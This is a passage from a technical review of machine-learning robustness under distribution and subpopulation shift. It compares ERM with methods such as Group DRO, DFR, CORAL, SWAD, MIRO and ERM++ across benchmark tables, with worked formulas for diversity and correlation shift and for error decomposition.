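| Classifier retraining (CRT) | 66.1 | 74.6 | 65.3 |
| Group DRO | 64.5 | 74.7 | 63.5 |
| Class resampling | 64.3 | 74.3 | 63.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| **ERM** | 59.9 | 41.7 | 61.5 |
| Focal loss | 57.9 | 42.1 | 59.3 |
| CVaR DRO | 57.8 | 50.2 | 58.5 |
| LDAM | 56.0 | 36.0 | 57.8 |
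| Learning from Failure | 52.9 | 13.7 | 56.5 |

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) and CRT both retrain only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network on balanced data. Simple resampling again nearly matches Group DRO. Focal loss, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure, three of the four methods that score below ERM, give extra weight to examples that are hard for a network to classify. Without group labels, they may emphasize ambiguous or mislabeled examples instead of rare groups.

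More than half of Group DRO's advantage over ERM comes from CheXpert, and that part may be due to a poorly trained ERM baseline. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained ERM for longer and with stronger image augmentation. Its worst-group accuracy on CheXpert rose from 41.7% to 75.6%, about the same as DFR's. Across the eight datasets with results for every method, the better-trained ERM averages 69.5, compared with 61.5 for the original ERM, 68.5 for CRT and 70.1 for DFR. The comparison is unfair to CRT and DFR because they started from the weaker networks, but it shows that ordinary training choices can matter as much as rebalancing.

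Yang and colleagues also found that, on several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their worst class, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of that class were false alarms. In medical diagnosis, these false alarms could cancel much of the benefit.

### Features or classifier

The success of CRT and DFR suggests that ERM learns useful features but combines them badly. To test this, Yang and colleagues split each network into a featurizer and a classifier and trained each part either normally or on balanced data. The table shows the gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM, in points, from training each part on balanced data.

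| Shift | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, the features from ordinary training were good enough, and nearly all the gain came from balancing the classifier. Under attribute imbalance, balancing the classifier had no effect, while balancing the features helped slightly.

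The zero for attribute imbalance probably depends on the missing group labels. Balancing classes cannot correct a shortage of patients of one race. Yang and colleagues also count MultiNLI as attribute imbalance, and its classes are already equal. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, Group DRO, which used group labels, beat ERM on MultiNLI by more than 10 points. Attribute imbalance can therefore be corrected in some cases when the attribute is labeled.

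Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why retraining the last layer works, since earlier studies had seen gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. ERM was also trained on the held-out examples, so both methods used the same amount of data.

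This helps explain DFR's other large gain in SubpopBench, on Waterbirds, where it scored 89.0% and ERM scored 69.1%. DFR retrains on validation data, and the Waterbirds validation set is better balanced than its training set. Some of the 20-point difference therefore comes from better-balanced data.

### Which groups to balance, and how much

Rebalancing can do harm if it uses the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help, because the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

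Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four image and text datasets and trained 306 models. A spurious attribute agreed with the label in 95% of examples from one subgroup and 80% from another, so ERM did worse on one of the two. Its accuracy on the worse subgroup averaged 70.5%. Applying Group DRO or resampling to those subgroups gave 69.4%, because changing their sizes doesn't change the spurious correlation within each one. Defining the groups by the spurious attribute and the label instead raised accuracy to 77.9%. With noise in half of these group labels, accuracy was still 74.1%, so the noisy labels were more useful than exact labels for the original subgroups.

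Estimated groups can sometimes replace labeled ones. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy across five tabular benchmarks of 72.6% for its method with estimated groups and 71.8% for Group DRO with true ones. But Delzer and Bender found that an automated tool for discovering groups performed poorly when the minority was very small, which is when group labels matter most.

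Exact balance is not always the best target either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealized classifier for about 118,000 mixtures of four groups. Exact balance gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups, and a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%.

Pan and colleagues also used their theory to choose a target mix of groups for resampling in a synthetic version of Waterbirds. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 37.6%. Repeating minority images until the groups were equal gave 36.6%, while discarding majority images gave 83.7%, which supports Idrissi and colleagues' preference for subsampling. Resampling to the calculated target instead of equal groups gave 54.1% when repeating images and 84.8% when discarding them. The gain over balancing would usually be smaller,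 because Pan and colleagues chose a starting mixture for which their theory predicted a clear advantage.

### Groups missing from training

Balancing can do little when the test groups are missing from training. In SubpopBench, three class-reweighting methods scored exactly the same as ERM on Living17, where the test images show types of animals absent from training. This is probably because its 17 classes are the same size, so they all get the same weight.

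To and colleagues report larger gains from replacing the last layer with 15 classifiers, each of which compares an image with a learned prototype of every class. A penalty pushes the prototypes of the same class apart. Compared with their better-trained ERM, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 53.3% to 63.0% on Living17 and from 33.3% to 50.0% on NICO++.

The NICO++ result is not evidence about unseen groups, because the classifiers train on validation data, which in NICO++ include the combinations missing from the training set. Several methods also score exactly 33.3% or 50.0% in all three runs, so the worst group may contain only a few images. Living17 is better evidence, because its validation images appear to show the same types of animals as its training images. The 9.7-point gain on Living17 suggests that an ensemble can sometimes help where rebalancing cannot.

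The features a model learns can also depend on whether a group was in the training data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) removed the minority groups from the data used to learn features, then retrained the last layer with those groups included. Performance still dropped for every method tested, and ERM did much worse than random guessing on the worst group.

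Counterfactual knowledge distillation can fill an empty group with altered images, because its teacher supplies the missing information. Delzer and Bender point out that Group DRO and DFR cannot work when a group is empty, since they need examples from every group.

Leaving a subgroup out of the training data does not always make a model less accurate on that subgroup. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on datasets of constant size while varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when fine-tuned without them as when fine-tuned with them, whereas a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from a source left out of fine-tuning.

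The effect tended to be larger when the two subgroups were farther apart in the pretrained network's features. Alloula and colleagues also prove a limited version of this result. If the features of two subgroups have nearly the same distribution within each class, retraining the last layer on a different mixture cannot change one subgroup's accuracy much more than the other's. Checking this condition requires labeled examples from both subgroups, and in domain generalization there are none from the target.

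## Experiments that separate kinds of shift and sources of error

CORAL beat ERM on CivilComments but scored far below it on Camelyon17. Benchmark scores alone don't show why, because real datasets differ in many ways at once. Some researchers have therefore measured which kind of shift each dataset contains, built shifts by hand, or divided a network's error into parts. Building a shift by hand makes the cause of a drop in accuracy clear, but doesn't show how often such shifts occur in practice.

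### Diversity shift and correlation shift

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues distinguish two ways in which test data can differ from training data. Under diversity shift, some feature values appear in only one of the two sets, as when the test photographs show cows on snow and no training photograph contains snow. Under correlation shift, features present in both sets change their relation to the label, as when cows appear mostly in pasture in the training photographs but mostly in desert in the test photographs, and both backgrounds occur in both sets.

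Both measures leave out the features that determine the label, such as the shape of the animal, and apply to the remaining features $z$. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution, with each class equally common in both. Let $S$ contain the values of $z$ that occur in only one of them, and $T$ the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_S|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

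$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Each lies between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either distribution.

Suppose that $z$ is the background of a photograph, so that the integrals become sums, and that cows and camels are equally common:

| Background | Share of training photos | Cows among them | Share of test photos | Cows among them |
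|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 50% | 90% | 32% | 40% |
| Desert | 50% | 10% | 32% | 60% |
| Snow | 0% | – | 36% | 50% |

Only snow belongs to $S$, so $D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\times0.36=0.18$. For pasture, the square root is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.32}=0.4$, and the share of each animal changes by 0.5, for a total of 1 over the two animals. Desert gives the same numbers, so $D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12(0.4+0.4)=0.4$. If every test photograph showed snow, then pasture and desert would also belong to $S$, and $D_{\text{div}}$ would reach its maximum of 1.

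*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction and describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift.

### Measuring the two shifts

Nobody has a list of the relevant features of a photograph, so Ye and colleagues train a network to find them. The network predicts from an image and its label whether the example came from the training or the test data. To predict well, it has to extract features whose frequency or relation to the label differs between the two. Ye and colleagues then estimate the density of the training examples and of the test examples in the space of these features. Regions where one of the densities is practically zero count toward diversity shift, and regions where both are clearly above zero count toward correlation shift. The procedure requires labeled test data, so it can be used to describe a benchmark but not to prepare for a target domain that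 hasn't been seen yet.

They checked the estimator on versions of Colored MNIST with a single training domain. When color matched the label for 10% of training digits and 90% of test digits, the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.8, and the estimate was 0.67. When they lowered the test rate to 50%, the formula gives 0.4, and the estimate was 0.34. Both estimates are somewhat low but in the right order. When the test digits were blue, a color absent from training, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93.

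The table shows where common datasets fall.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

NICO consists of photographs of animals and vehicles in different settings. Ye and colleagues arranged it, like CelebA, so that the setting or a person's gender predicted the label in training. The four DomainBed datasets of real images in the table contain almost no correlation shift, so results on them say little about methods designed to remove spurious correlations. (A later section takes up the argument that popular benchmarks lack harmful correlation shifts.)

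The sizes of the estimates are less reliable than the division into two kinds of shift. Camelyon17's estimate of 1.07 is above the theoretical maximum and has an error of 0.80. On PACS, estimates of diversity shift made with another family of networks ranged from 0.49 to 2.68, but estimates of correlation shift stayed below 0.02.

The surprising entry is ImageNet-V2, a test set whose creators repeated ImageNet's image collection process. Ye and colleagues suggest that a subtle correlation shift helps explain why networks do worse on it. But ImageNet-V2 has only about ten images per class. Noise in the estimated densities adds to the absolute differences in the formula, so this noise may account for part of the 0.49.

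### Which methods beat ERM on each kind of shift

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other algorithms, using ResNet-18 for every dataset except Colored MNIST. An algorithm gained a point for each dataset on which it scored above ERM's error bar and lost a point for each on which it scored below it. The table lists these points and the accuracy in percent for the four diversity-shift datasets (PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and the three correlation-shift datasets.

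| Method | Diversity points | Average accuracy | Correlation points | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1 | −1 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7 | −1 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4 | −2 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| **ERM** | 0 | 70.5 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| CORAL | 0 | 69.5 | −1 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3 | 0 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
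| VREx | −1 | 70.0 | +1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| Group DRO | −1 | 68.9 | +1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| Domain-adversarial | −2 | 69.6 | −3 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 |

RSC, MMD and SagNet outperformed ERM on diversity shift, while VREx and Group DRO outperformed it on correlation shift. No algorithm outperformed ERM on both. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best method may depend on the kind of shift, which would help explain why methods look no better than ERM on average.

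The evidence for this specialization is weak. SagNet earned a point on PACS for a lead of only 0.1 because ERM's error bar there rounds to zero. MMD has two points but a lower average than ERM, because its accuracy on Terra Incognita was 4.3 percentage points lower. VREx and Group DRO have positive scores only because of Colored MNIST, where Ye and colleagues used oracle selection. In the 30 comparisons on CelebA and NICO, only RSC on NICO scored above ERM's error bar.

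Group DRO made only a small gain on CelebA in this experiment, but its gains were large under subpopulation shift, where its groups were the four combinations of gender and hair color. In this experiment it was given two training domains, in which gender predicted hair color 96% and 92% of the time. These domains are so similar that focusing on the worse one does little to break the correlation.

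Results on ImageNet-V2 also fit the idea of specialization. CORAL, SagNet and RSC, which had matched or beaten ERM on diversity shift, all scored below it on this test. RSC came last, with 28.3% against 32.4% for ERM. CORAL trailed ERM by half a point, which was within CORAL's error bar.

A stronger pretrained model can help with both kinds of shift. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) adapts a large model trained on images and text. It beat every *OoD-Bench* entry by more than 20% on NICO and around 10% on PACS. Since those entries used ResNet-18, much of the gain probably comes from the pretrained model rather than the method of adapting it.

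### Shifts set by hand

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) controlled the shift directly in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. In each dataset, they chose one attribute as the label and another as a nuisance, then decided which combinations of the two would appear in training. In dSprites, for example, the label is shape (ellipse, heart or square) and the nuisance is color. In their main design, the test set contains all combinations equally often.

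| Shift | Training data in dSprites | What helped most overall |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Each shape has its own color, with a few exceptions | Learned augmentation |
| Low-data drift | Blue shapes are rare | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data shift | There are no blue shapes | Pretraining and simple augmentation |

The first row is a correlation shift, low-data drift is a form of subpopulation shift, and the last row is a diversity shift. The baseline was ordinary training with rare combinations sampled more often, which made it harder to beat than plain ERM.

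Pretraining often improved results substantially, especially on the four simpler datasets, but it did not always help on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Simple augmentation generally improved results under all three shifts. The specialized methods (IRM, CORAL, Mixup, domain-adversarial training and SagNet) brought limited gains, mainly when some attribute values were rare or missing. Domain-adversarial training was the best of them, but it rarely did much better than simple augmentation.

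Learned augmentation trains a second network to change a nuisance attribute of an image, such as turning a red heart blue. This breaks the link between shape and color. The method requires a color label for each training image, which is the same kind of information that CORAL and IRM use as domain labels. Its success under spurious correlation suggests that domain labels can be useful even when penalties based on them help little.

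The kind of shift did not determine which method worked best. Augmentation or domain-adversarial training worked best on new hospitals in Camelyon17, while a vision transformer and a very simple network worked best on new cameras in iWildCam. Random color changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but hurt performance on Camelyon17, where Hong's changes to the staining had helped.

The difficulty of a shift also depended on the choice of label. When Wiles and colleagues left some shapes out of dSprites and had the methods predict color, every method was almost perfect, but predicting shape with some colors left out was much harder. They tried only three learning rates and, for IRM and CORAL, four penalty strengths, so their results do not show the best that each method could do.

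In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues extended this design to several shifts at once, with 26 algorithms and more than 100,000 models. Combined shifts usually reduced performance more than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones made little difference. Simple augmentation again gave the best results overall.

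They also found that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with others, which fits poorly with the specialization reported in *OoD-Bench*. Their design tests this question more cleanly because they could change the shift within a single dataset, whereas *OoD-Bench* compares different datasets. But the methods they tested include augmentations and different networks, which may help across more kinds of shift than a change of objective.

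### Splitting the error on a new domain

Knowing the shift still leaves open where the network goes wrong. Its features may fail to separate the classes in the new domain, or the features may be good and the classifier wrong. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate these cases with four error rates. $E_0$ is the network's error on the source domains. $E_1$ is the target error of the best classifier that anyone could fit to the network's features using target labels. $E_2$ is the target error of a single classifier fitted to source and target data together, and $E_3$ is the target error of the network as trained. Then

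$$E_3=E_0+(E_1-E_0)+(E_2-E_1)+(E_3-E_2).$$

Suppose the four rates are 2%, 8%, 10% and 25%. The total of 25% then splits as follows:

| Component | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting, $E_0$ | 2 | The network has not fully learned the source domains |
| Test set inseparability, $E_1-E_0$ | 6 | The features do not separate the classes in the target |
| Training-test misalignment, $E_2-E_1$ | 2 | The classes are separable, but no single classifier suits source and target |
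| Classifier non-invariance, $E_3-E_2$ | 15 | A suitable shared classifier exists, but training did not find it |

In this invented case, most of the error could be removed by changing only the last layer.

Galstyan and colleagues applied the method to a version of Colored MNIST in which each domain has its own set of colors for the digits. Most algorithms had an error above 80% on an unseen domain. The first two components of the error were close to zero, so the features still separated the digits within each domain. The error came from misalignment, from the classifier, or from both. Most algorithms had made the features similar across the source domains, but the new domain's features were still easy to distinguish from those of the source domains.

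The one exception was a method that penalizes statistical dependence between features and domain. With the penalty at the right strength, the features matched in the new domain too, and error there fell to 9%, the same as in training. A stronger penalty destroyed useful information and raised the training error.

On Camelyon17, the largest component of error for networks that performed well was test set inseparability. During training, features from different hospitals became harder to tell apart, even under plain ERM, while features from the test hospital became worse at separating tumors from healthy tissue. CORAL and domain-adversarial training aim to make features from different hospitals similar, so this result gives little reason to expect them to help here. Galstyan and colleagues say they don't know whether the growing similarity caused the loss of useful features.

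To test whether the classifier alone could do better, they took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze its features and trained only the last layer. ERM's error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. Removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it to 7.0%. Group DRO (7.8%) and IRM (8.1%) did no better. The hospitals were easy to tell apart in the frozen features, so a network can do well on a new hospital without domain-invariant features.

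The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the network trained from scratch had a different architecture and no pretraining. The estimated components are also imperfect, since ERM's error at the validation hospital was 9.7%, below the estimated lower limit of 12.3%.

The features were good enough under the spurious correlations in SubpopBench, but they were the larger source of error in fully trained Camelyon17 networks, where retraining the last layer could recover only part of the lost performance.

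### Spurious backgrounds in generated images

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make about 152,000 realistic pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. The dataset has two kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty. In the one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures share a common background. In the hardest of these tasks, bulldogs appear mostly in the jungle during training but always on mountains in the test, and mountains were the usual background for dachshunds in training.

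In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two breeds share another pair. The test swaps the pairs. The table gives test accuracy in percent for a pretrained ResNet-50, and the last column gives the average for ResNet-18.

| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard | Average | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
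| **ERM** | 77.5 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 80.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 | 63.5 |
| IRM | 75.5 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 67.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 | 60.6 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| CausIRL | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 70.5 |
| MMD-AAE | 78.8 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 70.2 | 71.9 |

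CausIRL and MMD-AAE, like CORAL, penalize differences between feature distributions. All six methods reached 98% or 99% accuracy on new pictures like the training data, so the drops in accuracy come from the change of background. ERM's mistakes are further evidence of this, since it often labeled a dog as the breed that had appeared with that background in training.

CORAL beat ERM by 7.3 points on average, compared with 1.3 points on DomainBed's five datasets of real images. Lynch and colleagues chose models by validation on the training domains, so the gain did not depend on seeing target data. This is good evidence that a specialized method can reduce reliance on a spurious background. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers used ERM's performance to decide which combinations of breeds and backgrounds to call easy, medium and hard. Choosing tasks on which ERM does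 badly can exaggerate its disadvantage.

The many-to-many tasks are difficult because each pair of breeds is perfectly correlated with a pair of backgrounds in both training domains, so a model cannot learn from the training data that the link is spurious. CORAL's gains on the two harder versions probably come from a general tendency to suppress background features, which happens to help on this test.

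CORAL's success here also conflicts with its results in *OoD-Bench*, where it tied with ERM on Colored MNIST and scored slightly lower on CelebA and NICO. All of these are correlation shifts. MMD-AAE ranked first with ResNet-18 but only matched ERM with the larger ResNet-50. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) similarly found that the best methods on one benchmark performed poorly on another. It recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem. That advice is hard to follow in domain generalization, because judging the similarity requires some knowledge of the shift to come.

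## Experiments in which specialized methods beat standard training

CORAL's seven-point lead on Spawrious is one of the larger wins for a method that uses domain labels. On DomainBed's five datasets of real images, the biggest gains over ERM come from methods that hardly use those labels. Most of them average a network's weights over the course of training or keep its features close to the pretrained ones. Researchers disagree about whether these are domain generalization methods or just better standard training.

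### Weight averaging

Late in training, a network's weights keep changing even when its accuracy on source data barely does. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) found on PACS that ERM tends to end near the edge of a flat region of the training loss, meaning a region within which small weight changes make little difference. The loss surface is different in a new domain, so a network near the edge is more likely to land on a steep part of it. Averaging the weights from many points in training gives a network closer to the center.

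Their method, stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD), has four steps:

1. Train with ERM at a constant learning rate and keep measuring the loss on held-out source data.
2. Start averaging at the first point where the next few measurements bring no improvement.
3. Stop when the loss has stayed above 1.3 times its value at the starting point (1.2 times on VLCS) for six measurements in a row.
4. Average the weights from every training step between those two points and use the result as the final network.

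SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy on the five datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM in DomainBed. Some of this gain came from longer training. Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on DomainNet, which raised ERM's accuracy there from 40.9% to 44.0%. Their own ERM averaged 64.2% across the five datasets, 2.7 points below SWAD. That gap is about twice CORAL's lead over ERM in DomainBed.

*Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) simplified the procedure by averaging weights from near the start of training to the end, which leaves nothing to tune. Combining the predictions of six averaged networks gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for an ensemble of six ordinary networks.

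Averaging also made it easier to choose a checkpoint. With one camera location of Terra Incognita held out, the rank correlation between source validation accuracy and target accuracy during a training run rose from 0.12 to 0.83. The correlation also rose when each of the other three locations was held out. Source accuracy was still a poor guide for choosing between separately trained networks.

In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues averaged the weights of up to 60 networks from separate training runs. This method, DiWA, works only if the runs start from the same pretrained weights and use fairly similar hyperparameters. Otherwise the averaged network can be worse than the individual networks.

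The table compares these methods with the ERM baseline from the same study. All use ResNet-50.

| Method | Domain labels in the objective | ERM | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | No | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| CORAL with SWAD | Yes | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| Averaging within one run (Arpit and colleagues) | No | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| Ensemble of Averages | No | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | No | 65.6 | 68.0 |

The methods marked "No" use domain labels only to balance the training batches, as ERM does in DomainBed.

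### Why averaging helps

Cha and colleagues prove an upper bound on the target error. The bound includes the highest source loss in a neighborhood of the weights, which is low in a flat region, and the difference between the source and target distributions. Ramé and colleagues object that flatness does not reduce the difference between the distributions. They also point to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that searches for flat regions directly. SAM averaged 64.5% in the SWAD experiments, and adding SWAD to it gave 65.5%, less than SWAD with plain ERM. Flatness may still be part of the explanation, because SWAD found flatter solutions than SAM on PACS.

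Ramé and colleagues argue that an averaged network behaves like an ensemble. For squared error, the expected error of an average of $M$ networks is approximately

$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance},$$

as long as their weights are close together. Bias is the error of the networks' typical prediction. Variance measures how much predictions differ between training runs, and covariance measures how far the networks deviate in the same direction. If the covariance is half the variance, averaging 20 networks cuts the last two terms together to 52.5% of the variance of a single network. Averaging 60 cuts them only to about 51%. Adding more networks therefore helps little unless they also make different mistakes, which is why DiWA varies the hyperparameters.

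Averaging helps under diversity shift because the training data provide little information about the unfamiliar inputs, so different runs give different predictions. Under correlation shift, every run learns the same spurious feature, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this failure on Colored MNIST. Diversity shift dominates in DomainBed's real images, so the benchmark favors averaging.

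### Staying close to the pretrained features

Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, start from an imaginary network that works in every domain. They want the trained network's features to carry as much information as possible about that network's features. Since no such network exists, they use the pretrained network in its place. Their method, MIRO, adds to the ERM loss the penalty

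$$\lambda\Big(\log|\Sigma|+(z_0-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_0-z)\Big),$$

where $z_0$ contains the pretrained features of an image and $z$ its current features. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds learned variances. A large variance lets a feature move away from its pretrained value at little cost, but the logarithm makes large variances expensive. The penalty does not use domain labels.

| Pretrained network | ERM | MIRO |
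|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 64.2 | 65.9 |
| Vision transformer from CLIP | 61.1 | 73.7 |
| RegNet, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images | 68.0 | 74.1 |

The 12.6-point gain with CLIP is large partly because ERM did so badly. Ordinary fine-tuning damaged the pretrained features enough that CLIP scored below a ResNet-50 pretrained on far fewer images. Averaging can also prevent much of this damage. With the RegNet, ERM plus SWAD reached 73.2%, and Arpit and colleagues reached 75.6%, more than MIRO alone, by averaging within a single run. Combining MIRO with SWAD raised accuracy further, to 77.3%.

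### The dispute over the baseline

The SWAD paper presents weight averaging as a domain generalization method and compares it with ERM without averaging. Earlier papers treated averaging as an optional addition. *SelfReg* (2021), for example, tested it alongside its own new method but left it out of the DomainBed results to keep the comparison fair.

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues make averaging part of the baseline. They train until accuracy on held-out source data stops improving, then retrain on all the source data. They also start from a better pretrained ResNet-50 and make smaller changes, such as training the new last layer first. This version of ERM reached an average accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 68.1% for MIRO with SWAD and 68.0% for DiWA.

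The comparison favors ERM++, because the other methods had neither the better starting network nor the extra training data. ERM++ scores 67.6% without the better starting network, 67.7% without retraining on all the data, and 65.9% without averaging, all below the best earlier result. When Teterwak and colleagues added MIRO to ERM++, the score rose by half a point to 69.4%, compared with a gain of 1.7 points when MIRO was added to the ordinary baseline. The effect of adding MIRO to ERM++ varied by dataset, with a gain of 2.2 points on Terra Incognita and a loss of 1.0 on PACS.

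With a vision transformer, ERM++ scored 78.6% and MIRO scored 73.7%, but they again started from different pretrained networks. When ERM++ started from CLIP, as MIRO did, it scored 76.9%. The pretraining data may also have included some of the target images. Teterwak and colleagues searched for copies of 200 images from each dataset in LAION-400M, a public collection that resembles the data used to pretrain such networks. They found near-exact copies of about 8% of the OfficeHome sample and 9% of the PACS sample.

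Weight averaging can reasonably be counted as better standard training, because it keeps the ERM objective and also improves accuracy on familiar data. When Arpit and colleagues mixed all the domains of OfficeHome and tested on held-out images from the same mixture, averaging raised accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6%. The gain on new domains was smaller, from 66.6% to 70.6%. However the technique is classified, it benefits someone who needs a model to work in a new domain.

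The classification matters more for judging whether domain labels help. A fair test applies weight averaging to both methods. With SWAD, CORAL scored 67.3% and ERM scored 66.9%, a lead of only 0.4 points for CORAL. CORAL used its default settings, and tuning might have increased the lead.

### Extreme spurious correlations in clinical data

Averaging does not address spurious correlations, which IRM and several other methods were designed to handle. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, compared ERM with seven such methods on medical data. One task was to predict deaths in hospital from 30,680 patients' records of their first 48 hours in intensive care. The models were trained on data from three regions and tested on a fourth, the southern United States. The other task was to diagnose chest X-rays from a hospital outside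 the United States after training on two American collections. Results are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

On the intensive care data, ERM trained on other regions scored 0.879 in the South, while a model trained on the South's own data scored 0.852, so there was apparently no harmful shift to correct. The X-ray data did have a harmful shift, with ERM averaging 0.862 over eight diagnoses, compared with 0.894 for a model trained on the target hospital's data. Even so, none of the seven alternatives did better than ERM. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but ERM's standard deviation over five repetitions was 0.053, so this difference could be due to chance.

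Zhang and colleagues then added a misleading clue to the intensive care data. They gave each patient's record a copy of the correct answer but flipped some of the copies, including 90% of those in the target region. The table shows results under training-domain validation. The best alternative is the method with the highest target score, and choosing it this way somewhat exaggerates its advantage.

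| Average share of wrong copies in training | ERM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

The largest gain came when the clue was most reliable in training, but even then the best method did worse than random guessing. Without the clue, standard training (ERM) scored 0.879. Choosing the model on data from a separate region, where half the copies were wrong, made a much bigger difference than changing the method, raising ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678 in the hardest case.

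In another test, the clue was noise in the patients' recorded weight, and the noise depended on whether the patient died. The methods did better when the strength of this link varied more between the training regions. ERM rose from 0.388 to 0.556, and a method that penalizes differences in loss between domains rose from 0.418 to 0.655. When the clue was stronger, every method stayed below 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the death rates so that most men and few women died in the training data, while women were more likely to die in the target data. ERM scored 0.766, and the alternatives scored between 0.750 and 0.782. None of the alternatives made the predictions fairer to both sexes while improving overall performance.

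The paper suggests that the added clues were easier to detect than real spurious correlations, which are subtler and involve many features. IRM also needs training domains that differ enough to expose the unstable features, and no one knows how many hospitals that would take. The paper also found that a hospital with enough labeled records usually did better by training on its own data than by using any of these methods.

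### Penalties that do not raise the training error

Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, offer a different explanation for the poor results of penalty methods. A penalty may shrink the gap between source and new-domain error but raise the source error by more. In the WILDS results they examined, CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine datasets, but ERM had the better out-of-distribution score on seven.

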